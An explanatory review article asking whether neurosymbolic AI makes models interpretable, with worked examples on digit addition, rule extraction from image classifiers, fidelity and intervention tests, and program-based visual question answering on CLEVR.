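# Does Neurosymbolic AI Make Models More Interpretable? Evidence from Vision, Knowledge Bases and Science

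## What a neurosymbolic system shows its user

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as programs, logical rules and equations. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights on examples until the function gives mostly right outputs. Networks handle photographs and handwriting well, but nobody can tell from the weights why a network gave a particular answer. A person can read programs and rules, and a computer can execute them exactly, but their input must already be in symbols.

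Researchers disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic AI. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives the lack of a clear definition as one of the main reasons for reviewing the field. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition. It includes language models that write Python code and call an interpreter, and also Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a network proposes steps of a mathematical proof and a formal proof checker verifies them. Despite this disagreement, many researchers make a similar promise that a person can see how the system reached its output because part of it is symbolic. How much the person can see depends on which part is symbolic.

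### From raw input to answer

A common design has two stages. A network M, with weights θ, turns raw input x (an image, say) into concepts, which are named symbols like "red", "cube" or "the digit 5". A symbolic program P then computes the answer y from the concepts:

$$y = P(M_\theta(x))$$

*Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi et al., 2024) gives the example of identifying a plant's species from a photograph of one of its leaves. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from the pixels. In the paper's system, a neural network predicts the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree written in Python picks the species from those features.

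The standard teaching example is even smaller. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that adds two handwritten digits. DeepProbLog is a logic programming language in which a neural network can supply the probabilities of facts. The program for this task is a single rule: if the first image shows the number N₁ and the second shows N₂, the sum is N₁ + N₂. The network only has to map an image of a digit to a number.

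If the network reads images of a 3 and a 5 correctly, the program returns 8, and the trace records the steps (first digit 3, second digit 5, sum 8). Now suppose the system returns 9. A network that maps pairs of images directly to sums would show the user only the 9. With the trace, the user can see that the program correctly added a 3 and a 6, and that the network misread the second image. Changing the 6 to a 5 and running the program again gives 8.

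In practice the network outputs a probability for each digit, and the trace gets less tidy. DeepProbLog computes the probability of a sum by adding up every pair of digits that would produce it:

$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} p(c_1 \mid x_1)\, p(c_2 \mid x_2)$$

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 2, and the second image 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 6. The pair (3, 5) has probability 0.36 and the pair (2, 6) has 0.16, so a sum of 8 gets 0.52, while 7 and 9 get 0.24 each. If the digits are really 3 and 5, almost a third of the support for the right answer comes from (2, 6), where both digits are wrong. A complete trace would list both derivations, but a display of only the most likely pair would hide the second.

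The same kind of debugging works on somewhat richer problems. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini model to extract symbols from images of simple solids and an ordinary program to answer questions about them. When asked what a green cylinder was made of, the system answered rubber, but the correct answer was metal. The intermediate symbols showed that Gemini had labelled the cylinder as rubber and the program had passed that label on.

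Manhaeve and colleagues trained the digit network only on sums, without labels for individual digits, so nothing in the training data directly ties the output named "5" to pictures of a 5. This matters a good deal for how much such traces are worth. Labels for the concepts (concept supervision) can be expensive to collect, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that most systems of this type don't need them and don't use them.

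### Where the symbols sit

Authors also use the word "interpretable" for designs that show the user much less than this.

The oldest of these starts from a trained network and extracts if-then rules from it. Researchers have done this since the late 1980s, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review. Some methods write rules for each unit in the network and then merge them. Others feed the network inputs, record its outputs and learn rules that reproduce them, without looking inside the network. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces this second approach to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik.

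When rules are extracted from a network, the user reads the rules, but they are a separate model and the network still produces the answers. Researchers usually measure how well the two match by fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree, but two models can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that extracted rules often approximate the network's decision boundary (where its answer flips from one class to another) without describing its internal computation. Such rules may be enough for a user who wants a compact summary of how the network behaves, but a user who wants to know why it rejected a particular loan application could get a reason that played no part in the decision.

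Designers can also use symbolic knowledge during training only. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, so a designer can add a term that grows when the outputs break a rule. Marconato and colleagues use a simplified driving task with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. One well-known penalty, the semantic loss, is

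$$\mathrm{SL} = -\log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\,y)\ \text{satisfies}\ K} p_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Here K is the rule, y is the correct label, and the sum covers every combination of concepts c consistent with y under K. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the correct label is "stop", the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the correct label is "go", only the combination with neither present fits. Its probability is 0.08, so the penalty is about 2.5. Training adjusts the weights to make such mismatches rarer.

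After training, the designer can discard the rule. The network outputs "stop" or "go" directly, and the knowledge, as Marconato and colleagues put it, "plays no role during inference". This saves memory and time, but the network produces no reasoning trace when it runs. It may still have outputs for "pedestrian" and "red light" that a person can inspect, but it does not compute its decision from them. Unless training has driven the penalty to exactly zero, the network can output "pedestrian" and "go" for the same image, and even a zero penalty in training may not carry over to new images. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, reviewed 191 studies and concluded that those contributing only a new loss function or regularization method had not improved interpretability.

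In the third design, which the digit example uses, the symbolic part stays in place when the system runs. For the driving task, the network outputs probabilities for the concepts, and a reasoning step applies the rule to them to get the action. A person can inspect the concept values, the rule and the derivation of the action, and can change a value to see what the system would do. With a probabilistic reasoning layer like DeepProbLog's, an action that contradicts the concepts has probability zero. Some related methods also use the rules at run time but can still output a label that violates them. One example is logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

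The penalty and the probabilistic layer have much the same effect on the underlying network. Marconato and colleagues report that both produce concept networks that comply with the rule when trained to the optimum. Two cars could therefore have equally good detectors for pedestrians and red lights, but only the one with the probabilistic layer would produce a trace that an accident investigator could examine.

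### Interpretable by design

People who favour keeping the symbols at run time usually contrast it with explaining an ordinary network after the fact. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) makes this argument about language models that take actions, such as issuing refunds to customers. An explanation produced after the computation comes too late to stop a bad action, and the tools that produce it add their own approximation errors. Yang wants the system to expose intermediate checkpoints that a person can understand without a separate decoding tool, and that later steps depend on, so that changing a checkpoint changes what follows. In the refund example, the amount is a checkpoint that the company can inspect and correct before the refund is issued.

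Yang proposes making only the checkpoints readable and leaving the network between them opaque, because large networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Forcing each dimension to stand for one concept would remove most of that capacity. The paper reports no experiments. Yang also concedes that most existing neurosymbolic models use a small network for a narrow task, and that nobody has yet built a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's range.

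Stein and colleagues go further and call the program "a faithful explanation of the output". An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output. The program is almost trivially faithful for P, because the program in the trace is the one that ran, but it doesn't describe what M computed.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim. It says that neurosymbolic models can typically count as interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. Each condition excludes many models. The paper grew out of a working group at an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation.

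The first is about whether anyone can follow the reasoning. A person can check a trace with two digits and a sum in a second, but no one will read the equally explicit record that a solver can produce when it works through millions of variables. Marra and colleagues give no figure for the bound. In the same paper, they recommend connecting networks to such solvers because these can handle problems beyond any human. A system may therefore have to give up some of its reasoning power to stay readable.

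They illustrate a failure of the second condition with a network that is shown three images of digits and trained only on the requirement that the first two numbers add up to the third. A network that outputs 0 for every image satisfies this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0. The program runs correctly and its trace is short and legible, but the symbols have nothing to do with the images. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system satisfies its rules and gets its answers right using concepts with unintended meanings. Marconato and colleagues likewise say that the interpretability of these systems depends on concepts meaning what a user would expect.

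Marra and colleagues also admit that, even when both conditions hold, the trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. In the digit example, the user learns that the network mistook a 5 for a 6, but not whether the cause was a smudge, an unusual pen stroke or some quirk of the training images. For that, they point to separate methods for studying the inside of networks.

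Assessments of the field differ on how much this limit should count. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) argues that a hybrid can be harder to interpret than a plain network, because the user now faces both a black box and its interactions with a reasoner. The paper also sees a benefit in the split, since the network gets a smaller, more focused job and automated reasoning already has good tools for explaining the symbolic side. Zhang and Sheng are more pessimistic. Of the 191 studies they reviewed, they rated explainability as low in 74, medium-low in 110 and higher in only seven. They based these ratings on reading the designs, without testing users, and counted the opaque network heavily against the whole system. One system in the lowest group extracts digits from images and adds them by an explicit rule, much as DeepProbLog does. That system could well qualify as interpretable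 by design under Marra and colleagues' criteria, provided it extracts the correct digits.

### Three areas and three questions

These claims can be tested on working systems in three areas. In visual question answering, a network detects objects and their properties in an image, and a program works through the question one operation at a time. In knowledge base completion, a system predicts facts missing from a knowledge graph, a store of triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). Chiatti and colleagues contrast methods that learn readable rules for this task with methods that compare vectors. In symbolic regression, a search procedure looks for a formula that fits a set of measurements. In one method that Zhang and Sheng describe, a network proposes the formula symbol by symbol and is adjusted according to the fit. The form y = P(M(x)) suits visual question answering best. In symbolic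 regression, the formula is the finished product, and a scientist can use it without looking at the network that proposed it.

The evidence from each area has to settle three questions. Does the trace describe the computation that gave the answer, or a tidier one? Does each symbol match the concept it names, so that the system applies "pedestrian" to pedestrians and to nothing else? And can people use what they see? A faithful trace with well-grounded symbols may still not help its reader, so it has to be tested on people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends asking them to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, find the cause of an error and propose a fix that works when tested.

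## How interpretability is measured

Interpretability has no unit of its own, so researchers measure things they expect to correlate with it, such as the length of a rule list or how often a person can predict what a model will do. An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A shorter rule list is easier to read but may match the output of the network it describes on fewer inputs, and people can find an explanation convincing even if it describes a computation the model didn't perform.

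### What there is to measure

Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), distinguished three kinds of model transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense on its own. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. In the digit-adding example, the addition rule is simulatable and decomposable, but the network that maps images to digits is neither. Lipton also warned against judging a model by its form, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Later researchers scored simulatability by how well a person who has the model or its explanation can predict the output.

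In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of interpretability into three levels by realism. At the most demanding level, the intended users do their real work with the system, as when doctors diagnose patients with its help. The next level still involves people but gives them a simpler task. Researchers might show volunteers an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output for a new case. At the least demanding level, researchers compute a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, without involving users or volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already shown to be understandable.

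Neither scheme covers explanations that are clear but wrong. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg address this problem for language systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to the model's reasoning. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model never used.

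Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers can't establish faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, or by comparing it with explanations that people wrote. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful explanation would point to the water, so it would score badly when compared with human annotations that outline the boat. They also tell researchers not to assume that a model is inherently interpretable. Neurosymbolic researchers have not always followed this advice. A team at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, ranked systems as interpretable by definition.

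### Rules from an image classifier

These tests can be applied to NeSyFOLD (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023), a system that starts from a trained convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. Such a network slides small filters, called kernels, across the image, and each kernel produces a map of where it responded. Some kernels in the last convolutional layer respond mainly to recognisable things like beds or stoves.

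*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the 2026 overview, describes how NeSyFOLD derives rules from a neural network. NeSyFOLD runs all the training images through the network and records how strongly each kernel in the last convolutional layer responds to each image. It then converts each response to a 1 or a 0, using a threshold based on that kernel's average response and spread, so that each image becomes a row of ones and zeros. A rule-learning algorithm, FOLD-SE-M, finds rules that predict an image's class from its row. These are general rules with exceptions, like "birds fly, unless they are penguins".

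The first version of a rule might be "the image shows a kitchen if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not". A labelling step then replaces the kernel numbers with words, producing rules such as "the image shows a bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". In a workshop paper, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta note that a rule interpreter can also justify a single prediction.

The rules can replace part of a network or explain the original network, and each use needs different evidence. Padalkar and colleagues build a new model in which the rules replace every layer after the last convolutional one. The rules make that model's final decision, so they are faithful to this step in the same way as the addition program in the digit example. But a company might keep its original network and use the rules only to explain it. The later layers of that network use the full range of kernel responses,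 while the rules use only ones and zeros. The rules are therefore an approximation of the original network, and someone has to check how good it is.

NeSyViT, a successor, applies a similar method to vision transformers, which are harder to treat this way because they spread information across the whole network and have no separate filters to name. It replaces the transformer's final classification layer with a newly trained "sparse concept layer". The training loss penalises activating too many units, pushes each unit towards 0 or 1, and pulls images of the same class together while pushing different classes apart. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the resulting ones and zeros. These rules describe the modified transformer, so a good match with it would not show that they also describe the original.

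### Agreement with human labels

The word "bed" in a NeSyFOLD rule comes from a comparison with human annotation. For each kernel, the system picks the images that activate it most strongly and marks the regions responsible. It compares those regions with outlines of objects that people have drawn by hand, and gives the kernel the name of the best match. The score for a match is the intersection over union:

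$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by either region}}$$

The highest-scoring name can still be wrong. Suppose a pillow activates a kernel, but the marked region is coarse and covers 300 pixels. All 80 pixels of the pillow lie inside it, so "pillow" scores 80/300, or 0.27. The visible part of the bed has 420 pixels, 200 of them inside the region. "Bed" therefore scores 200/520, or 0.38, and the kernel gets the name "bed".

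A kernel's name can also fail to match what the rule counts, because the name comes from the images that activate the kernel most strongly, while the rule counts every response above the threshold. A kernel named "bed" could respond more weakly to sofas but still pass the threshold, and the rule would then count a sofa in a living room as a bed. To detect such errors, researchers would have to check the name against a wider sample of images, including ones that activate the kernel only moderately.

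*Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) also names its symbols after training, but in a much simpler setting. Its task uses a three-by-three grid in which handwritten digits stand for X, O or a blank cell. The researchers checked whether each of the network's three output units for a cell responded consistently to one of these marks, and named it accordingly. A mismatch is easy to notice when there are only three possible meanings, whereas a kernel in a network trained on photographs could respond to almost anything, including things the annotators had no word for.

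When a system's concepts have names from the start, researchers can count how often those concepts agree with human labels. The percentage of matches can make a detector for something rare look better than it is. If five images in 100 contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is right 95 times. Counting missed pedestrians and false alarms separately would reveal the problem. Even good results only show that the concept matches its name on the images tested, not that the system used the concept to reach its answer.

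### Fidelity

With f for the network, R for the extracted rules and x₁ to xₙ for the test inputs, the formula for fidelity is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x_i \text{ for which } R(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n}$$

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a set of rules gives the same answer as the network. A user can't tell from fidelity alone whether the network relies on the same features as the rules. Suppose the two give the same class for 92 of 100 photographs of rooms, a fidelity of 0.92, and that the rule for "bedroom" requires a bed while the network relies on curtains. Most of the bedrooms in the photographs have both, so the rules and the network usually agree. The eight disagreements might include a hospital ward with beds and no curtains.

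Fidelity also needs a baseline for comparison. If the network labels 80 of the 100 photographs "bedroom", a rule that always answers "bedroom" has a fidelity of 0.80 without explaining anything about how the network classifies them.

An average can also hide poor agreement on the cases people care about. The same 0.92 could come from agreement on 88 of 90 ordinary rooms and four of ten studio flats. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. In *Symbols and Neurons*, they warn that a compact set of rules can miss minority cases in this way, and they recommend checking fidelity separately for each group.

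Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the correct ones. If the network in the example is right on 90 of the 100 photographs, the rules could be right on as few as 82 or as many as 98, depending on where the eight disagreements fall. With 98 right, the rules would be better than the network at recognising rooms because they failed to copy eight of its mistakes. *Logic of Hypotheses* reports that its models recover decision rules "with high fidelity", but it gives F1 scores for the extracted formulas, which measure performance on the task. Good task scores for both the network and the formulas are encouraging, but the two could still make different mistakes.

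*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network into a list of rules with perfect fidelity, meaning that the full list always gives the same output as the network. A shortened list agrees with the network less often, but for most of the datasets tested it still had higher fidelity than an ordinary decision tree or TREPAN, an older extraction method. The first few rules accounted for most of the agreement, so a reader could get a fair summary from the top of the list but would have to read further to find the unusual cases.

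*ERIC* (2020), which extracts rules from convolutional networks, gives a reason for this trade-off. Rules need discrete conditions, so the extraction method has to sort continuous values into a few categories, which loses information. In NeSyFOLD, for example, a kernel response just above the threshold and one far above it both become 1, so the rules can't distinguish them even though the original network can treat them very differently.

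*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) calls a fidelity of 100% "a perfect transformation from the neural network into rules". That claim is too strong if the figure comes from test data, because the network and the rules could still differ on other inputs. An exact method can prove that they agree on every possible input, but even this guarantees only that their outputs are the same.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* applies this point to NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned by studying its internal parts. The paper argues that rule extraction usually answers a different question, whether a compact symbolic program can summarise the network's behaviour, but it regards the two as complementary. This argument seems right for the original networks, and a high fidelity score doesn't weaken it. It is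 weaker for a new model in which the rules make the final decisions.

The same paper describes a related problem with transcoders, which are simpler, more readable networks trained to imitate one layer of a large network. A transcoder may predict the layer's output well by memorising or taking some other shortcut, then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to train it to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. The derivatives describe how the output changes when the input changes slightly, so a transcoder that matches them must respond to small changes as the layer does. This is a much stricter test than matching outputs alone, though it still compares behaviour.

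### Changing something and watching the answer

Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses beds to recognize bedrooms by removing the beds. Suppose they paint out the bed in 50 photographs that both the network and the rules classify as bedrooms. If the rules describe the network correctly, both should change their answers. If the rules change all 50 answers and the network changes only 15, the two agree on just 15 of the 50 edited images, even though the rules' fidelity on ordinary photographs may still be 0.92.

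This kind of intervention can reveal dependence that agreement alone can't. But painting out a bed leaves an odd patch, and the network may be reacting to the patch instead of the missing bed. An intervention can also miss real dependence. If a network uses both the bed and the pillow, and either is enough for "bedroom", removing the bed alone changes nothing. Researchers then have to remove features in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

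Researchers can also intervene on the system's internal values. This is easy in a neurosymbolic system that keeps its program at run time. They can change "pedestrian" from false to true, run the rule again, and see whether the car stops. If the concepts affect the answer only through the program, the car has to stop, as the rule requires. The test confirms that the concept affects the answer as described, but it can't show that the concept has the right meaning. A "pedestrian" detector that actually responds to zebra crossings would also pass.

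Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to predict named concepts first and then compute the answer from them, are harder to judge. Stan and colleagues list the ability to intervene as a benefit of these models and "concept leakage" as a limitation. Leakage means that a concept's score carries information about more than the concept. If the score for "pedestrian" is a number between 0 and 1, training can make 0.7 mean "pedestrian in a city" and 0.9 mean "pedestrian in the country", and the next stage can use the difference. Someone who corrects the score to 1 then changes more than they intended, and the answer may get worse even though the concept is now right.

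*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* makes a similar point about steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal values to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A steering vector can have the intended effect and also activate an unrelated feature that happens to go with it. So researchers need to check both that the answer moves in the expected direction and that answers that shouldn't change stay the same.

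### Size

The easiest way to measure interpretability is to count the rules, the conditions in each rule and the distinct concepts, which requires no volunteers. FOLD-SE, the family of algorithms that includes FOLD-SE-M, is explicitly designed to keep these counts low and fairly stable as datasets grow.

Researchers have found several ways to shrink NeSyFOLD's rules. One is to train the network with Elite BackProp, which penalises most kernels for each class so that only a small "elite" group responds strongly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that this often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller, with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. NeSyFOLD-G, a variant by Padalkar and Gupta (2023), instead groups similar kernels before extracting the rules. A group can then appear as one condition, where its kernels might have needed one each.

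A 60% reduction in the number of rules helps a person who has to read them, but how much it helps depends on the starting number. Cutting 50 rules to 20 could make a list readable, but cutting 5,000 to 2,000 would not. Size also depends on what is counted. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no tests on every path can have up to 1,024 paths, so a person can follow a single decision by reading ten conditions but has to read every path to know the whole model. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* therefore reports the average number of conditions per rule along with the number of rules. Neither number measures how hard each condition is to understand. The trees in that paper can combine several inputs in one condition, and a weighted sum of 12 measurements takes more effort to understand than "age over 60".

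Size also doesn't measure whether the symbols make sense. The rule "kitchen if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not" would be just as short if the names of two objects replaced the kernel numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives an example of a NeSyViT rule that classifies an image as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. The rule is short, uses familiar words and may work well when the only alternatives are a few other types of room, but by itself it would also classify a photograph of a beach as a bathroom.

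Stan and colleagues write that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability", which they say also depends on the type of logical expression, its size, and how the system groups and names the conditions. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. That is a reason to expect long rules to cause trouble, but it doesn't set a limit for a reader who can look back at the rules on a page. To find such a limit, researchers would have to vary the length of the rules and see when readers start to make mistakes.

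### Human performance

In a typical experiment on simulatability, one group of people sees a model's inputs and outputs, and a second group also sees explanations. Both groups then predict the model's output on new inputs. If the second group does better, they have learned something about the model from the explanations. Other experiments test whether explanations help people find the cause of an error, decide when to overrule the system, or finish a task faster.

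Test cases where the network is wrong are much more informative than cases where it is right, because predicting a mistake requires knowing something about the network itself. If a network recognises rooms correctly 90% of the time, anyone who can tell a kitchen from a bathroom can predict its output 90% of the time by ignoring the explanation and naming the room, so the explanation can improve their predictions only slightly.

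Asking people how well they understand a model, or how much they trust it, is also a risky substitute for testing them. Stan and colleagues cite an experiment with 3,800 participants in which people who saw a transparent model were worse at catching its large mistakes, an effect that a questionnaire about trust could have missed.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that when an explanation helps people perform well, this is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. An explanation might tell a doctor which symptoms generally indicate a disease and so improve her diagnoses, even though the network based its prediction on something else. That may be a success if the goal is better diagnosis, but the same explanation would mislead an investigator who wants to know why the network made a particular error.

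### How often anyone measures

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), by Meike Nauta and colleagues, reviews how more than 300 papers evaluated the explanation methods they introduced at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, showing example explanations and leaving readers to judge them. One in five tested their explanations on users.

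The review also lists 12 properties that a good evaluation might cover. Some correspond closely to the tests above. "Correctness" is faithfulness to the model, "compactness" is size, and "coherence" is agreement with what people already know or believe. Separating these properties makes it harder for a paper to show that its explanations are short and then claim they are correct. The review covers explanations of all kinds, including heat maps over images, so the proportions it reports may not hold for neurosymbolic systems.

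The largest recent evidence on symbolic methods comes from Stan and colleagues, who narrowed almost 50,000 records from four databases, covering January 2017 to June 2025, to 273 studies. Of these, 79 extract symbols from a trained network, 71 use symbols during training, and 123 build them into the model. The reviewers recorded how each study evaluated its method and concluded that evaluation practices are "heterogeneous" and studies with human subjects "scarce". They give no count for either, so their finding is not directly comparable with Nauta and colleagues' one in five.

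The review lists 37 entries from fields such as healthcare, finance and robotics, with a column for the evidence or impact that each study reported. Typical descriptions are "compact rule lists" for what the user sees and "human-readable expressions triggering decisions" for the evidence. None of the entries includes a numerical score for interpretability or any mention of a test with users. Many describe the form of the explanation again in the evidence column instead of reporting a measurement. However, the entries are one-line summaries, and the original papers may contain more.

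The review leaves out preprints and lower-ranked journals and conferences, and its keyword search missed important work on concept bottlenecks because those papers use other terms. It gained 11 papers after peer reviewers pointed out omissions. The review recommends that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy, and that anyone proposing a symbolic method for high-stakes use test it with users or auditors.

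## Answering questions about images by running a program

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question in ordinary English and returns a short answer. Most of the evidence about neurosymbolic systems for this task comes from two datasets, CLEVR and GQA. CLEVR has computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions generated by software from 90 templates. Each question comes with the program that answers it, so researchers can check a system's program as well as its answer. GQA has photographs and questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets.

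### From picture to table to answer

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes NS-VQA, a system with three parts. A scene parser, made of neural networks, finds the objects in the image and writes a table with one row per object. A question parser, also a neural network, translates the question into a sequence of operations. A program executor, written in ordinary Python with no learned parts, then runs the operations on the table in order.

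Take the question "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" and a picture with four objects. A correct table would look like this, with a single number standing in for the 3D coordinates that NS-VQA records:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cube | red | large | rubber | 1 |
| B | cube | purple | small | metal | 3 |
| C | sphere | grey | large | metal | 5 |
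| D | cube | red | small | rubber | 8 |

The program for the question has seven operations. The third column below gives each operation's result on the correct table. The last column gives the results if the scene parser makes one mistake and records cube B as red.

| Operation | What it does | Correct table | B recorded as red |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene | lists all objects | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
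| filter_shape[sphere] | keeps the spheres | C | C |
| unique | takes the only object out of the list | C | C |
| relate_left | lists everything to the left of that object | A, B | A, B |
| filter_color[red] | keeps the red objects | A | A, B |
| filter_shape[cube] | keeps the cubes | A | A, B |
| count | counts what is left | 1 | 2 |

A user who gets the answer 2 can check the trace against the picture, even without the correct column. Reading the trace backwards, the user sees that the program counted A and B, and that B passed the colour filter because the table lists it as red. In the picture, B is purple, so the error came from the scene parser, and the question parser and the executor worked correctly. Changing B's colour to purple in the table and running the program again gives 1.

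Some mistakes are harder to spot. The scene parser discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.9, so an object can be missing from the table. If A were missing, the program would correctly count zero red cubes in the table, and the user would have to notice the missing row. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the parser recorded A as purple and B as red, the program would count the wrong cube and still answer 1, and a user who reads traces only after wrong answers would miss both mistakes.

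The "unique" step is needed because the filter returns a list and relate_left takes a single object. If the question parser leaves the step out, the types don't match. NS-VQA then raises an error flag and picks a random answer from the possible outputs of the last operation, which for this question are numbers. A user who saw the number without the flag could easily mistake it for the program's result.

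### Testing the program and the scene parser

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people in an earlier study. Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 generated images with every object labelled. They first trained the question parser on only 270 questions paired with programs, then on many more paired only with answers, rewarding it whenever its program gave the right answer. With 90 programs instead of 270, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

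The 99.8% accuracy measures only NS-VQA's answers, which can be right even when the program is wrong. Yi and colleagues argue that an interpretable model should also produce the correct program, and they measured this separately. With 500 annotated programs for training, NS-VQA recovered 88% of the programs, and with 9,000 it recovered nearly all of them. IEP, an earlier neural module network (a system in which each step of the program is itself a small neural network), recovered only about half with 9,000 and sometimes reached the right answer through a wrong program. Yi and colleagues infer their broader claim, that running a symbolic program offers "full transparency", from the system's design.

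The same paper has a good test of whether the separate parts help in finding faults. In the training images of a CLEVR variant, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. A second set of test images swaps the two groups of colours. NS-VQA scored 99.8% on the familiar combinations and 63.9% on the swapped ones, which was worse than several ordinary networks. Yi and colleagues found that the scene parser had learned to judge shape from colour.

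They confirmed this by changing one part at a time. When they gave the shape network greyscale images, accuracy on the swapped combinations rose to 98.4%, although the system had never trained on any of those images. When they used a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR images and kept the same question parser, accuracy rose to 99.7%. These experiments measured the effect of a diagnosis, which is much stronger evidence than a sample trace. But the people who made the diagnosis had also built the system, so the result is only weak evidence of whether an outsider would have found the fault.

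### Learning with fewer labels

Labelling every object and writing out programs is practical for computer-generated scenes but laborious for photographs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system, NS-CL, that needs neither kind of label. It uses images, questions and answers to learn what "red" looks like and how to translate questions into programs. It still starts with a good deal of help, including a fixed set of operations, a list of the words that name concepts and an object detector trained on images with boxes drawn around the objects.

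NS-CL represents each concept as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. To decide whether an object is red, it converts the object's appearance into a colour vector and compares this with the vector for "red":

$$p(\text{object } i \text{ is red}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(\text{colour of } i,\ \text{red}) - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

Here sim is the similarity of the two vectors, γ and τ are constants, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The operations work on these probabilities. A filter gives each object the lower of its probability of being in the list so far and its probability of having the concept. A count adds up the probabilities in the list. Using probabilities makes the whole calculation smooth enough for training to adjust the concept vectors when an answer is wrong.

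Using probabilities also changes the trace. Suppose that, at the end of the question about red cubes, object A has a probability of 0.97, B (the purple cube) has 0.45, and C and D have 0.01 each. The count is 1.44, which rounds to the correct answer, 1. A trace with the probabilities would show the user that the system had almost counted the purple cube. After training, NS-CL can also run with yes-or-no decisions at every step. That trace would be easier to read but wouldn't show how close the purple cube came to being counted.

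NS-CL answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly. When Mao and colleagues checked its concepts against the true labels, about 99% of its decisions on colour, shape, size and material were correct. It scored lower on spatial relations, which they attribute to CLEVR having no questions that ask about these relations directly.

To check the programs, they ran each one on the true object tables, which ruled out perception errors, and more than 99.9% of the answers were right. This test checks only a program's answer, and Mao and colleagues point out that a wrong program can give the right answer on a particular scene. For example, "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may be the same object. However, a parser that regularly made this mistake would fail on other scenes, so a score above 99.9% over a whole validation set is good evidence that most of its programs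 are right. For photographs, the evidence about traces is a demonstration by example.

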